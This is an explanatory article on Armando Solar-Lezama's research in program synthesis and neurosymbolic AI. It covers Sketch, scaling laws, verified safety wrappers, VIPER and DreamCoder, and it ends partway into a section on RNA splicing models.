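# Armando Solar-Lezama on neurosymbolic AI and the scaling of neural networks

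## Program synthesis and the case for scaling

Armando Solar-Lezama is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose field is program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification. A specification is a checkable description of what the program must do, such as a logical condition or a few sample inputs with their expected outputs. He helped found the modern version of the field with a tool for programmers, and later applied its methods to machine learning. His reason was that if a system learns a program, or something built partly out of programs, people can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it, which they mostly cannot do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

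Other AI researchers doubt that the extra structure is worth the trouble. Pure scaling is the view that more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) will give neural networks the abilities they still lack, with little structure built in by hand.

According to his MIT faculty page, Armando Solar-Lezama is Distinguished Professor of Computing and a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. He is also associate director and chief operating officer of CSAIL, MIT's laboratory for computer science and artificial intelligence, where he runs the Computer Assisted Programming Group. He has been on the faculty since 2008, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Armando Solar-Lezama named inaugural Distinguished Professor of Computing* (2023). He is lead investigator of "Understanding the World Through Code", a National Science Foundation project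 that aims to develop learned models resembling the ones scientists already write by hand as code. The foundation's budget for MIT's part ran from April 2020 to March 2025.

### Sketch and its holes

Sketch, the system that established his reputation, began as his 2008 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. Most researchers at the time took program synthesis to mean producing whole programs from scratch, and thought it hopeless. In *The Reality & Potential of Program Synthesis with Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, Woods quotes him remembering "hostility toward these kinds of ideas".

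Sketch handles a narrower task. The programmer writes the general structure of the code and leaves holes, typed as two question marks, where the details are fiddly. The synthesizer fills only these holes, and the programmer controls everything else.

Take a toy case. A programmer wants a multiplication that does the same job as x + x, and writes x * ?? along with the demand that the two agree for every whole number x. Call the missing value h. The task is then to find an h such that, for all x,

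x · h = x + x

The "for all x" requirement is hard to check because nobody can try every whole number. Sketch handles this by splitting the work between a solver, which generates candidate values for the hole, and a checker, which searches for an x for which they fail.

1. The solver has no constraints yet, so any value will do. Say it proposes 0.
2. The checker looks for an x on which x * 0 and x + x differ. It finds x = 1, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 2.
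3. That failing input becomes a constraint on the next proposal: 1 · h must equal 2. The solver proposes 2.
4. The checker looks for an x on which x * 2 and x + x differ. There is none, and the loop stops with x * 2.

In this example, one failing input was enough to determine h, even though the program must be correct on infinitely many. The input x = 0 would not have helped, because every h passes it. The checker can never return 0, however, since it reports only inputs on which the current proposal fails. Splitting the task also keeps each part manageable, because the solver only has to find an h that works on a short list of inputs, and the checker only has to check one finished program at a time. Researchers call this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Its last step, showing that no failing input exists, is a small instance of formal verification, a mathematical proof that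 a program meets its specification on every permitted input.

The program a synthesizer finds depends on the specification. If the programmer had given only one example, that input 2 should produce 4, then x * 2, x + 2 and x * x would all fit. Synthesizers that work from examples therefore usually limit their search to programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text-editing rule from a few filled-in cells, came out of this line of research, and one of Solar-Lezama's students worked on it.

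Sketch did less for programmers than Solar-Lezama had hoped. In an interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's program for industry, recorded after ChatGPT's release, he said that people still had to write a fair bit of code and that it took skill to judge which parts to leave to the synthesizer. As an aid to writing code, Sketch "proved to be not as effective". He said it worked much better as an "internal engine" for other tools that repeatedly face the same sort of synthesis problem. Hardesty (2014) reported in *System that automatically fills the gaps in programmers' code improved* that other MIT projects were already using Sketch this way, while Sketch as a product for developers still needed filling out.

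### When part of the program is a neural network

In the same interview, Solar-Lezama argued that program synthesis, a tool for programmers, can also be a way of learning about the world. If a machine can produce a small program that agrees with some observations, the program can serve as a hypothesis about whatever produced them. He mentioned gene regulation and linguistics as fields where people had tried this. But observations of the world are noisy and often come as images or sound, which classic synthesis handles badly. This led to interest in programs that contain neural networks.

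*Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a survey by six authors including Solar-Lezama, defines the terms. A symbolic component is a function that comes with symbolic code or at least a partial specification of what it does. A neural component is a black box with no specification given in advance, and it is differentiable, so an algorithm can tune its parameters in small steps. A neurosymbolic program combines neural components with either symbolic components or symbolic composition, a way of joining parts that imposes requirements where they meet.

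Consider a rule for a car: if the camera sees a pedestrian and the speed is above 5, brake. The comparison and the "if" are symbolic, and anyone can read them. The part that sees pedestrians is neural, because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian. Two neural networks and nothing else can also qualify, provided that a rule governs what passes between them, for instance that the first must hand the second a list of objects. The layers inside an ordinary deep network have no such rule at their joints. (The example also shows a limit. A proof that the car brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian is no proof that the network will report one.)

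Learning such a program means finding its discrete structure and the parameters of its neural parts together, so that the error on the data is small and any hard constraints are met. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible structures explodes as programs grow, and that each candidate may need its own round of neural training before it can be judged. A well-chosen DSL narrows the search, but someone has to choose it, and advocates of scaling distrust that step most.

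### Sutton's lesson and the power laws

The classic statement of their distrust is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake those with built-in expert knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

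Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. By that standard, the solver inside Sketch is acceptable, but the DSL is questionable because it encodes human decisions about which operations matter. The essay is an interpretation of history and contains no measurements; those came ten months later.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large family of Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and code to predict and produce more of it. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, or word pieces. For each model the researchers measured the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next.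 The loss fell along a smooth curve:

L(C) = (k / C)^0.05

where C is the computation spent on training, used as efficiently as possible, and k is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying C by a given factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor too. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times cuts it by about 21%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million.

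The returns are small for the money, but a modest drop in loss can mean a large improvement in prediction. A loss of 3 corresponds to uncertainty among about 20 equally likely next tokens (e^3), and an 11% cut reduces that to 14 or 15. Kaplan and colleagues also saw no bend in the curve at its upper end, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Two other findings by Kaplan and colleagues bear more directly on built-in structure. The first is that performance depended "strongly on scale, weakly on model shape": a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is limited evidence about built-in structure, because they compared neural networks of different widths and depths with each other, not with programs. The second is that larger models reached the same loss with less data than smaller ones. Advocates of scaling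 can use this result to answer the complaint that neural networks need too much data, since on this evidence a larger network would need less.

The power law also doesn't establish the case for pure scaling, which is a claim about abilities, because the law describes average prediction error. A model can lower its average error considerably and still get wrong the one token on which a program's correctness depends. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, since the slope differs between experimental settings. It also writes the law with a minimum loss that no amount of scale removes, so only the loss above that minimum shrinks.

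Both classics are dated. Sutton wrote before LLMs could do much, and the largest model in the 2020 experiments was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI introduced that year. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is about seven times faster.

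So scaling still works. But the curve has an odd shape if the pure version of the view is right. Under a single power law, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last, so steady growth in spending should produce a gradually flattening curve. A sudden steepening means that spending jumped or that something other than quantity improved, such as the training method or the data, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell which. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes two weaknesses in the measurement: the held-out sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series.

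Before 2026, the scores were flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, and infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what happens after pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the later phase of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. That phase also uses a great deal of computation, so Sutton could fairly count it as a win for general methods. But progress no longer quite fits the 2020 curves, which showed loss falling as a single quantity increased.

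### Whether he has joined this argument

Other people have explicitly set neurosymbolic AI against scaling. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", and Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*. Solar-Lezama appears never to have made the opposition explicit, and the contrast between his position and pure scaling is implicit in his work.

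Solar-Lezama's own views are clearest in interviews and profiles, where he says that some things are hard to do well "with purely neural models" and that code is a tool for reasoning very different from others, including deep networks. The detailed arguments for neurosymbolic learning are in papers with several authors, such as the 2021 survey and *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), where he is the last of ten authors. He was willing to sign the claims in these papers, but they are weaker evidence of his personal views than his own spoken statements.

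Solar-Lezama also does not fit neatly into any one camp. In the April 2026 podcast *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Armando Solar-Lezama* (MIT CSAIL Alliances, 2026), he sorted the public discussion of AI into utopians, alarmists and skeptics, and said that all of them were wrong. He came closest to a forecast about scaling the following month, when *Training the Next Generation of Computer Scientists with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama* (Woods, 2026) quoted him as expecting models to get "way better at anything that can be quickly and easily checked". He said this was because such tasks are easy to train on, and did not mention model size.

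## What neural networks lack and what programs would add

The most complete argument for programs that Solar-Lezama has co-written is the 2021 survey by Chaudhuri and colleagues, written when GPT-3 was the best-known large language model. They list several complaints about deep networks. Networks need a lot of data because they must learn even basic human knowledge from examples. They can fail on inputs only slightly different from those in training. Nobody can say which layers are responsible for which ability, so engineers can't extract a useful part and reuse it as they would with ordinary code. Networks are also hard to inspect or prove safe.

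These complaints reflect a distinction between two kinds of thinking. The survey follows the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argued that networks mainly automate fast, intuitive pattern recognition and that AI also needs slow, step-by-step reasoning. Solar-Lezama himself made much the same distinction in an interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances in about 2023. He said networks are very good at recognizing that a new problem resembles a familiar one, but not so good at working out exactly how one line of code affects another. This complaint has weakened the most, since language models have become far better at multi-step problems. The arguments about data, inspection and safety depend less on how capable the latest model is.

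### Fewer programs to rule out

When a learner chooses among many candidate programs, a bad one may do well on the training examples by luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. A DSL reduces the risk by limiting the candidates. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the general form of the argument, in which the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the language. For a finite list of programs, a textbook calculation gives actual numbers.

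Fix one program before looking at any data, and test it on n examples drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. The chance that its measured error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a result called Hoeffding's inequality. But the learner picks its program after seeing the data, so the estimate has to be good for every program on the list at once. If the list H contains |H| programs, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most |H| times as large. Requiring that chance to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

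n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the measured error should be within 10 percentage points of the truth (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). A language with 16 operations allows 16^5 = 2^20 programs of five operations, or about a million, and 878 examples are enough. For programs of fifty operations, there are 2^200 possibilities, which require 7,116 examples. Each doubling of the number of possible programs adds about 35 examples to the number required.

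The same formula gives unrealistically large answers for neural networks. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, trained a small recurrent network, a type that reads a sequence step by step, to label the behavior of laboratory mice. Its stated size implies roughly 48,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, those parameters can encode up to 2^1,536,000 different networks, and the bound then requires 53 million examples. The researchers had 12,404 sequences of 100 video frames, or 1.2 million labeled frames, many nearly identical to their neighbors. The network still outscored every program in the study on new videos.

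The bound guarantees that a certain number of examples is enough, but fewer may also be enough. It therefore can't explain why very large networks generalize or show that they won't. Kaplan and colleagues even found that larger language models need less data, contrary to what counting hypotheses would suggest.

Nor does a short list help if nothing on it is any good. Shah and colleagues also had programs and a network sort the behavior of fruit flies into seven actions. Their best search method produced programs with an average accuracy of 87.6%, against 96.3% for the network. If the language can't express the distinction that matters, more data won't close such a gap. (Both sides learned from the same 5,339 sequences, so the comparison doesn't test whether programs manage better on less data.)

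The formula also assumes that future cases resemble the training data, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues were partly concerned with cases that don't. The argument for using programs in such cases relies on their structure. For example, a loop that counts items works on a list of a thousand just as it does on a list of three. Houdini, a system described in the survey, trains a network to detect a digit in an image and later places it, unchanged, inside a program that counts how often the digit occurs in a list of images. The second task needs little new data because the network can already detect the digit. But deep learning engineers also reuse networks, often by keeping the trained layers of one and adding new layers for another task. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their modules as a generalization of this practice. Large language models take reuse further, since people use the same network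 for thousands of tasks without retraining it.

### Reading a classifier for mice

The survey's best exhibit for readability is a program from the mouse study, whose method is called NEAR. Solar-Lezama had no part in that work. The program decides, frame by frame, whether one mouse is sniffing another. In ordinary notation it looks like this:

```
for each frame:
    if 0.0217 × distance − 0.2785 > 0:
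        score = 3.7426 + weighted sum of four accelerations
    else:
        score = 1.822 − 0.2143 × distance
```

A higher score favors classifying the behavior as a sniff. The condition on the second line holds when the mice are more than about 12.8 units apart. The score then starts at 3.7426, and their accelerations raise or lower it. If the mice are closer, the last line applies, and the score is highest when they touch and falls as they separate. Shah and colleagues summarize the program as saying that mice are sniffing if they are close together, or if they are farther apart but their accelerations differ little.

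A biologist could immediately object to that. Two mice asleep at opposite ends of the cage both have zero acceleration, so on this reading the program would label them as sniffing. The program's accuracy, 0.87 against 0.89 for the recurrent network, doesn't reveal the problem. Being able to find such problems by reading the program is a good argument for readable models, even if this one is flawed.

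Accuracy also makes the program look better than it is, because the two classes are unbalanced and a classifier can be right on most frames but still be bad at finding sniffs. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when a classifier misses sniffs or reports false ones. One simple search method reached an accuracy of 0.85 but an F1 score of only 0.22. NEAR's two search methods averaged F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.45, and the network averaged 0.48.

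NEAR computes both branches of the "if" and blends them, using the condition only to set the proportions, because training by small adjustments works badly when the output jumps. With the setting Shah and colleagues list for the mouse data, the score for two touching mice is 57% of the "else" branch's score plus 43% of the other branch's. The printed program summarizes the calculation fairly well, but someone who followed it literally would sometimes get a different answer.

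Programs can become harder to interpret as they get longer. Shah and colleagues tested this tradeoff with NEAR, which has an adjustable penalty on complexity. With a heavy penalty, they got a very short program that reports a sniff when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. The program is easy to follow, but it is plainly a bad theory of sniffing, and its F1 was 0.22. With a lighter penalty, they got a program four times as deep, which they describe as harder to interpret. Its F1 was 0.46, nearly equal to the network's.

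Shah and colleagues limited these programs to weighted sums and simple operations to keep them readable. When a program contains neural networks, however, a name in the code may not match what the network behind it has learned. For example, a program might add two digits, each read from an image by a network, with training data that give only the correct sum. If every training pair is a 3 and a 5, a network that mistakes each for the other gets every sum right. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls this the program pitfall and gives real cases. In one, a puzzle about family relations, a network trained through a program supplied the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son. The program derived the right answer from it, so someone who understood every line of the program would still be misled about why the answer was right.

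A network's mistakes can also spoil the search for a program. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants to crop pictures of people holding baseball bats. The object detector misses one bat, so the synthesizer discards the correct program because its output doesn't match the user's example. Their tool keeps several plausible readings of each image and asks the user to settle the ones that matter. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods. Barnaby and colleagues also point out that many of the people who would use such tools can't program, so they can't check the result by reading it.

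### Replacing unsafe actions

Proofs about large neural networks are out of reach for most purposes. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that checking even simple properties of a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testing on samples is easier, but a strong guarantee may take an impractical number of them, and it wouldn't cover inputs that an adversary has chosen to cause failure. One of the survey's remedies is to leave the network unverified and put code around it that makes its mistakes harmless:

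h(x) = e(x, f(x))

Here x is the current situation, f is a neural network that proposes an action, and e is ordinary code that receives both. If the proposed action is on a list of safe ones, e passes it on. Otherwise e substitutes a safe action.

Take a car that must not exceed 30 meters per second. Once a second, the network looks at the current speed v and proposes a change in speed, a. The code e does the following:

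- if v + a is at most 30, it returns a;
- otherwise it returns 30 − v.

At a speed of 28, the code returns a proposal of −3 unchanged. A proposal of +5 would bring the car to 33, so the code returns +2 instead.

We can prove that the car never breaks the limit, whatever the network does, by letting a be any number. Suppose the car is at or below 30 now. If v + a is at most 30, the next speed is within the limit. If v + a is more than 30, the next speed is exactly 30. The limit therefore holds a second later and, by the same argument, at every later second. The same proof works for a network of any size, even one that someone has sabotaged. Formal-methods researchers call replacing f with an arbitrary value "nondeterministic choice", and software tools can apply the same reasoning to more complicated code.

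If the program is safe for every possible a, it is safe for the network's actual proposals. It might still be safe with the real network even if the proof fails. The method also can't prove some properties, such as that the car ever arrives, because an arbitrary network might propose staying at zero forever.

It also protects only against what someone thought to write down. If the specification only limits speed to 30 meters per second, a car can obey it and still drive into a wall. Adding a rule against hitting walls is harder than it seems. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 meters per second each second, stopping from 30 takes 90 meters, so code that intervenes only when the next action would cause a crash intervenes too late. The code has to reject any action that would leave the car with no safe action afterwards, which requires a correct model of the brakes and the road. The survey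 describes a 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues that constructs the safety check and the fallback action together, so that a fallback is always available when the check rejects an action.

The proof doesn't protect against sensor errors. If the speedometer shows 27 when the car is doing 30, the code will allow an increase of 3 and the car will do 33, even though the proof still holds. The problem is worse for rules about pedestrians, which depend on a neural detector. If the detector's output is also treated as arbitrary, the proof fails, because an arbitrary detector may miss everyone. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol such as "pedestrian" comes to correspond to anything in the world, and consider it especially tricky in programs that mix networks and code.

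So the construction works much better when the danger depends on physical quantities that instruments measure well than when the danger has to be recognized first, which is the job people give to neural networks.

### Code as a representation of knowledge

In the interview, at least, Solar-Lezama was more enthusiastic about science than about safety. He told MIT CSAIL Alliances that scientists today often express their theories as simulation code. He said a theory in code that makes precise predictions is one "that you can really take to the bank". He saw synthesizing programs from observations as a way to build up knowledge in this form.

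Solar-Lezama had made a more modest version of this claim in *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science*, written with Sun, Tjandrasuwita and four others. The paper argues that neurosymbolic methods can use what scientists already know about an experiment and return results that scientists can interpret. Its examples come from the study of behavior.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) supports the general idea. It calls a computer program the most general formal representation of knowledge possible, since it can express a simulation, an experimental protocol, a data analysis or a theory. But generality alone doesn't support Solar-Lezama's case, because a neural network is also a program, a very long one made of multiplications and additions. Scientists want a short program made of operations that mean something to people in their field.

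He praised code for being expressive, which is also in some tension with the argument about data, because a language reduces the number of examples needed by limiting what programs can express. A DSL for a science has to be able to express the true theory while excluding most false ones, and its designer has to decide what to include before knowing the theory.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) presents NEO, a system designed to work without a handwritten language. NEO learns a vocabulary of basic neural operations from data and combines them to explain what it observes. The structure remains program-like, with separate parts that recombine. But because no person defined the operations, someone has to work out afterwards what they mean, which brings back part of the interpretability problem.

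### The survey's concessions

Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the field still had far to go in 2021. They say an earlier wave of neurosymbolic research, in the 1990s, had limited practical impact. The programs that search could find still tended to be small. Shah and colleagues, for example, capped theirs at a depth of between 6 and 10. Deep learning models, by contrast, had reached hundreds of billions of parameters.

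Designing the language is also hard. One that is too restrictive excludes the interesting models, while one that is too permissive makes the search unmanageable and leads the learner to fit noise. Safety requirements also take careful work by hand. The survey acknowledges that neurosymbolic methods had yet to show that they could "clearly outperform the state of the art" in important applications, as deep learning had done in speech and vision. That is a large concession, because users would notice most of the advantages the survey claims only in a system good enough to use.

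In a later solo survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri still names scale and specification as the two main obstacles, although language models now help with both. The approach was "applicable in principle but not yet in practice" to real-world robots and to complex questions about ordinary text.

The 2021 survey suggests that more computation could help produce larger programs. It cites bigger datasets and faster machines as one reason to revive the field, and proposes specialized hardware for the search. Sutton would probably not object to relying on computation in this way. The survey also calls for neural networks to do more of the searching, as they do in NEAR, which builds a program from the top down, fills any missing parts with neural networks, and trains the whole. A network is flexible enough to imitate nearly anything the language could put in its place. So if the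 error stays high with the network there, no code is likely to do much better, and the search can turn to other candidates.

This is one reason Chaudhuri and colleagues regard program synthesis and deep learning as "part of a continuum". Programs like Sketch's, which have no neural parts, are at one end. Toward the other end are programs they call largely neural, which use a little code to connect a few networks and learn mostly through ordinary training. They admit that such programs give up some of the benefits of symbolic ones. The speed-limited car is an extreme case: its two lines of code guarantee the limit, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how the car drives.

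## Evidence from the systems he helped to build

A more ambitious approach than putting safety code around a neural network is distillation into code, which means training the network, finding a program that behaves approximately as it does, and using the program instead. Solar-Lezama and two MIT colleagues built such a system, VIPER, in 2018.

### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used decision trees to replace neural networks that play simple games. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current situation, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that leads to an action. It is therefore a complete policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Trees are easy to check but hard to train. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a method that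 trained trees without a teacher scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

VIPER trains them by imitation:

1. The network plays, and VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a tree to choose the same actions.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations the network would never have got into, and VIPER records what the network would have done there.
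4. VIPER adds these to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds (80 for Atari Pong), it keeps the best one.

A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, so it should copy it where mistakes are expensive. VIPER gives each situation s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onward. Q(s, a) is the total if the player takes action a now and follows the network afterwards, and the minimum is over all actions. If the ball is far away and the network expects 10 points, or 9.9 after the worst possible move, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move lowers the expected total from 10 to 4, the weight is 6, so VIPER draws that situation 60 times as often when it trains the tree. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) for a perfect score, while ordinary imitation, without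 the weights, needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Score of tree | Score of teacher | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes don't alter the action, at five situations | Under 3 s each |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
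| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | 200 | Not given | Returns to balance from small disturbances | 3.9 s |
| Half-cheetah (simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None | – |

The toy Pong result is the most instructive. In this version, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on indefinitely. They gave the rules of the game and the tree to Z3, an automatic solver, and used it to search for a starting position from which the ball would not return in time.

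Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played 50 test games perfectly. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to the top of the tree by hand. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either fix, Z3 proved that the player never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

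The network did not have this fault, so the distillation had introduced it, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. The tree played slightly worse than the network until someone repaired it, and after that only the tree had a proof.

The other proofs are narrower. The one for the moving cart-pole covers ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the stationary version, neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, so the researchers used a classical controller as the teacher. They had no model of the Atari game's dynamics, so they couldn't prove that the player never loses. They checked only how far the inputs could change, in five situations, before the tree chose a different action. On a separately trained network, a verification tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds for four of these situations and ran out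 of time after an hour on the fifth.

All the trees also received convenient inputs, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas the original Atari network worked from the screen image. The half-cheetah's tree has 9,757 nodes, which makes it too large a program for people to read in practice.

### DreamCoder

VIPER needed a teacher that had already mastered the task, and people still chose the form of the program. DreamCoder has no teacher and learns part of its own programming language. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) gave DreamCoder a collection of problems and a small starting language, and it built a library of new functions as it solved them. Solar-Lezama was one of the paper's nine authors.

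The system works in a cycle. It first searches for programs that solve the problems, trying them in order of the probability that a neural network assigns to each. It then looks for code that its solutions have in common. Suppose it has solved "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number in a list". The two programs share little code as written, but DreamCoder also considers equivalent versions of them, about 10^14 in this example, which it stores in a compact form. One version of each program uses the same function for applying an operation to every item in a list, which programmers call "map". DreamCoder adds such a function to the library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.

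Finally, it trains the network that guides the search. It usually has only 100 to 200 real problems to train on, which is too few for a large network. To get more, it generates random programs from its library and treats what they do as new problems, a process the researchers call dreaming.

The library helps because the number of candidate programs grows roughly as b^d, where b is the number of functions available at each step and d is the length of the program. With 20 functions, a ten-step program has about 10 trillion candidates. A library of 40 functions that shortens the solution to five steps leaves about 100 million, or 100,000 times fewer. The network in effect reduces b, because the search tries unlikely functions last. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list uses five function calls from its library. The same program written in the starting language has 32 calls, and Ellis and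 colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

DreamCoder trained on 128 text-editing problems, the sort of task Flash Fill handles, and was tested on 108 others from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of the test problems before training and 79.6% afterwards. Under the competition's more generous limits it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. DreamCoder used a single learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a separate handmade set of functions for each one.

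That improvement combines the effects of the library and the network. In the conference version of *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) separated these effects by switching off either library learning or the network. They tested each version on drawing pictures with a simulated pen and on building block towers. Neither reduced version ever solved more than 60% of the new problems, while the full system solved nearly all of them. In another task, the system saw five prices, such as $5.70 and $3.40, and had to produce more examples. The full system produced $2.40 and $3.30, while the version without library learning produced $5=50 and $7#40.

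The physics experiment was less dramatic than its description. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and basic list operations, and received numerical examples of 60 laws and identities from exam crib sheets. It constructed vector operations and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. The 2020 paper reports that DreamCoder solved 93% of them. According to the 2021 version, that was the best of five runs, and the average was 84.3%. An earlier system with a simpler way of building libraries averaged 81.1%. The examples were also generated from the laws themselves, so the task didn't involve choosing what to measure or handling messy experimental data.

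Training DreamCoder usually took a modest amount of computation, about a day on 20 to 100 processors. But when it started with only a dozen or so basic operations and a general way to write recursion, it needed about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, to learn 20 introductory programming exercises. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning "so much starting from so little" was probably not the best route to AI. They recommended building in broadly useful knowledge and learning specialized languages on top of it, and cited Sketch as an inspiration. Solar-Lezama coauthored this recommendation, which is close to the opposite of Sutton's advice.

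DreamCoder still depends heavily on its starting language, which for the list problems already included tests for prime numbers and perfect squares. The *shapeCoder supplemental*, which accompanies a competing system for visual programs, describes a test in which DreamCoder solved only about half the tasks in a simple language for shapes. It solved none that needed three "union" operations, although more computation might have helped.

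### Choosing who communicates

A program can also make one decision within a policy while a neural network handles the rest. Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* for teams of simulated robots that must reach their goals without colliding. Solar-Lezama was the last of eight authors.

A Transformer can coordinate such a team by assigning a weight to every message. But even a message with a tiny weight has to be sent, so every robot must send one to every other robot. For 20 robots, that means 380 messages per step, compared with 40 if each robot listens to only two others.

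Ordinary network training can't directly minimize the number of links the busiest robot has, because that number changes in whole steps. So Inala and colleagues first trained a Transformer with unrestricted communication. They then searched for a short program that chooses which other robots each robot listens to, scoring each candidate by how closely the robots' actions matched the original ones and how many links the busiest robot had. Finally, they retrained the Transformer to work with the remaining messages.

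In one task, where two groups of robots cross paths, the resulting program has two rules. Each robot listens to the nearest robot within a certain range of directions, which helps it avoid its neighbors, and to a random robot more than 3.41 units away, which helps it find a robot in the other group. The random choice matters because the robots all run the same program, so with a fixed rule, those in similar positions would tend to pick the same partner and overload it.

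On two navigation tasks, the combined system performed about as well as the full Transformer. On a third, in which robots had to divide up a set of goals, it did slightly worse than the full Transformer and about as well as one whose robots listened only to their nearest neighbors. Its communication load was lower than that of the competing methods on all three tasks. Those methods had the same limit on how many others each robot could listen to, so the program's advantage came from spreading the work of sending messages across the robots. In a further test, when half of all communication links failed at random, the search produced four rules instead of two, and performance stayed close to the Transformer's.

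The robots were points moving on a plane, and each already had a noisy estimate of where the others were. The rules explain only which robots listen to which. The neural network still produces the messages and movements, so someone who reads the rules can't tell why a robot turned left.

### RNA splicing

When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, cuts out some stretches and joins up the rest, a process called splicing. The work on splicing began with SpliceAI, a deep network that predicts the cutting points very accurately from the sequence of RNA letters, or bases. MIT's profile of Solar-Lezama describes such a model as "not particularly useful" for understanding, because it doesn't show biologists how the process works.

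Certain proteins attach to RNA and encourage or suppress cutting nearby. *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAM, a model built around this fact. One part of SAM finds sequences that look like cutting points. Another marks where each of 79 proteins probably attaches, starting from laboratory measurements. A final network predicts the cuts from these two sets of marks alone.

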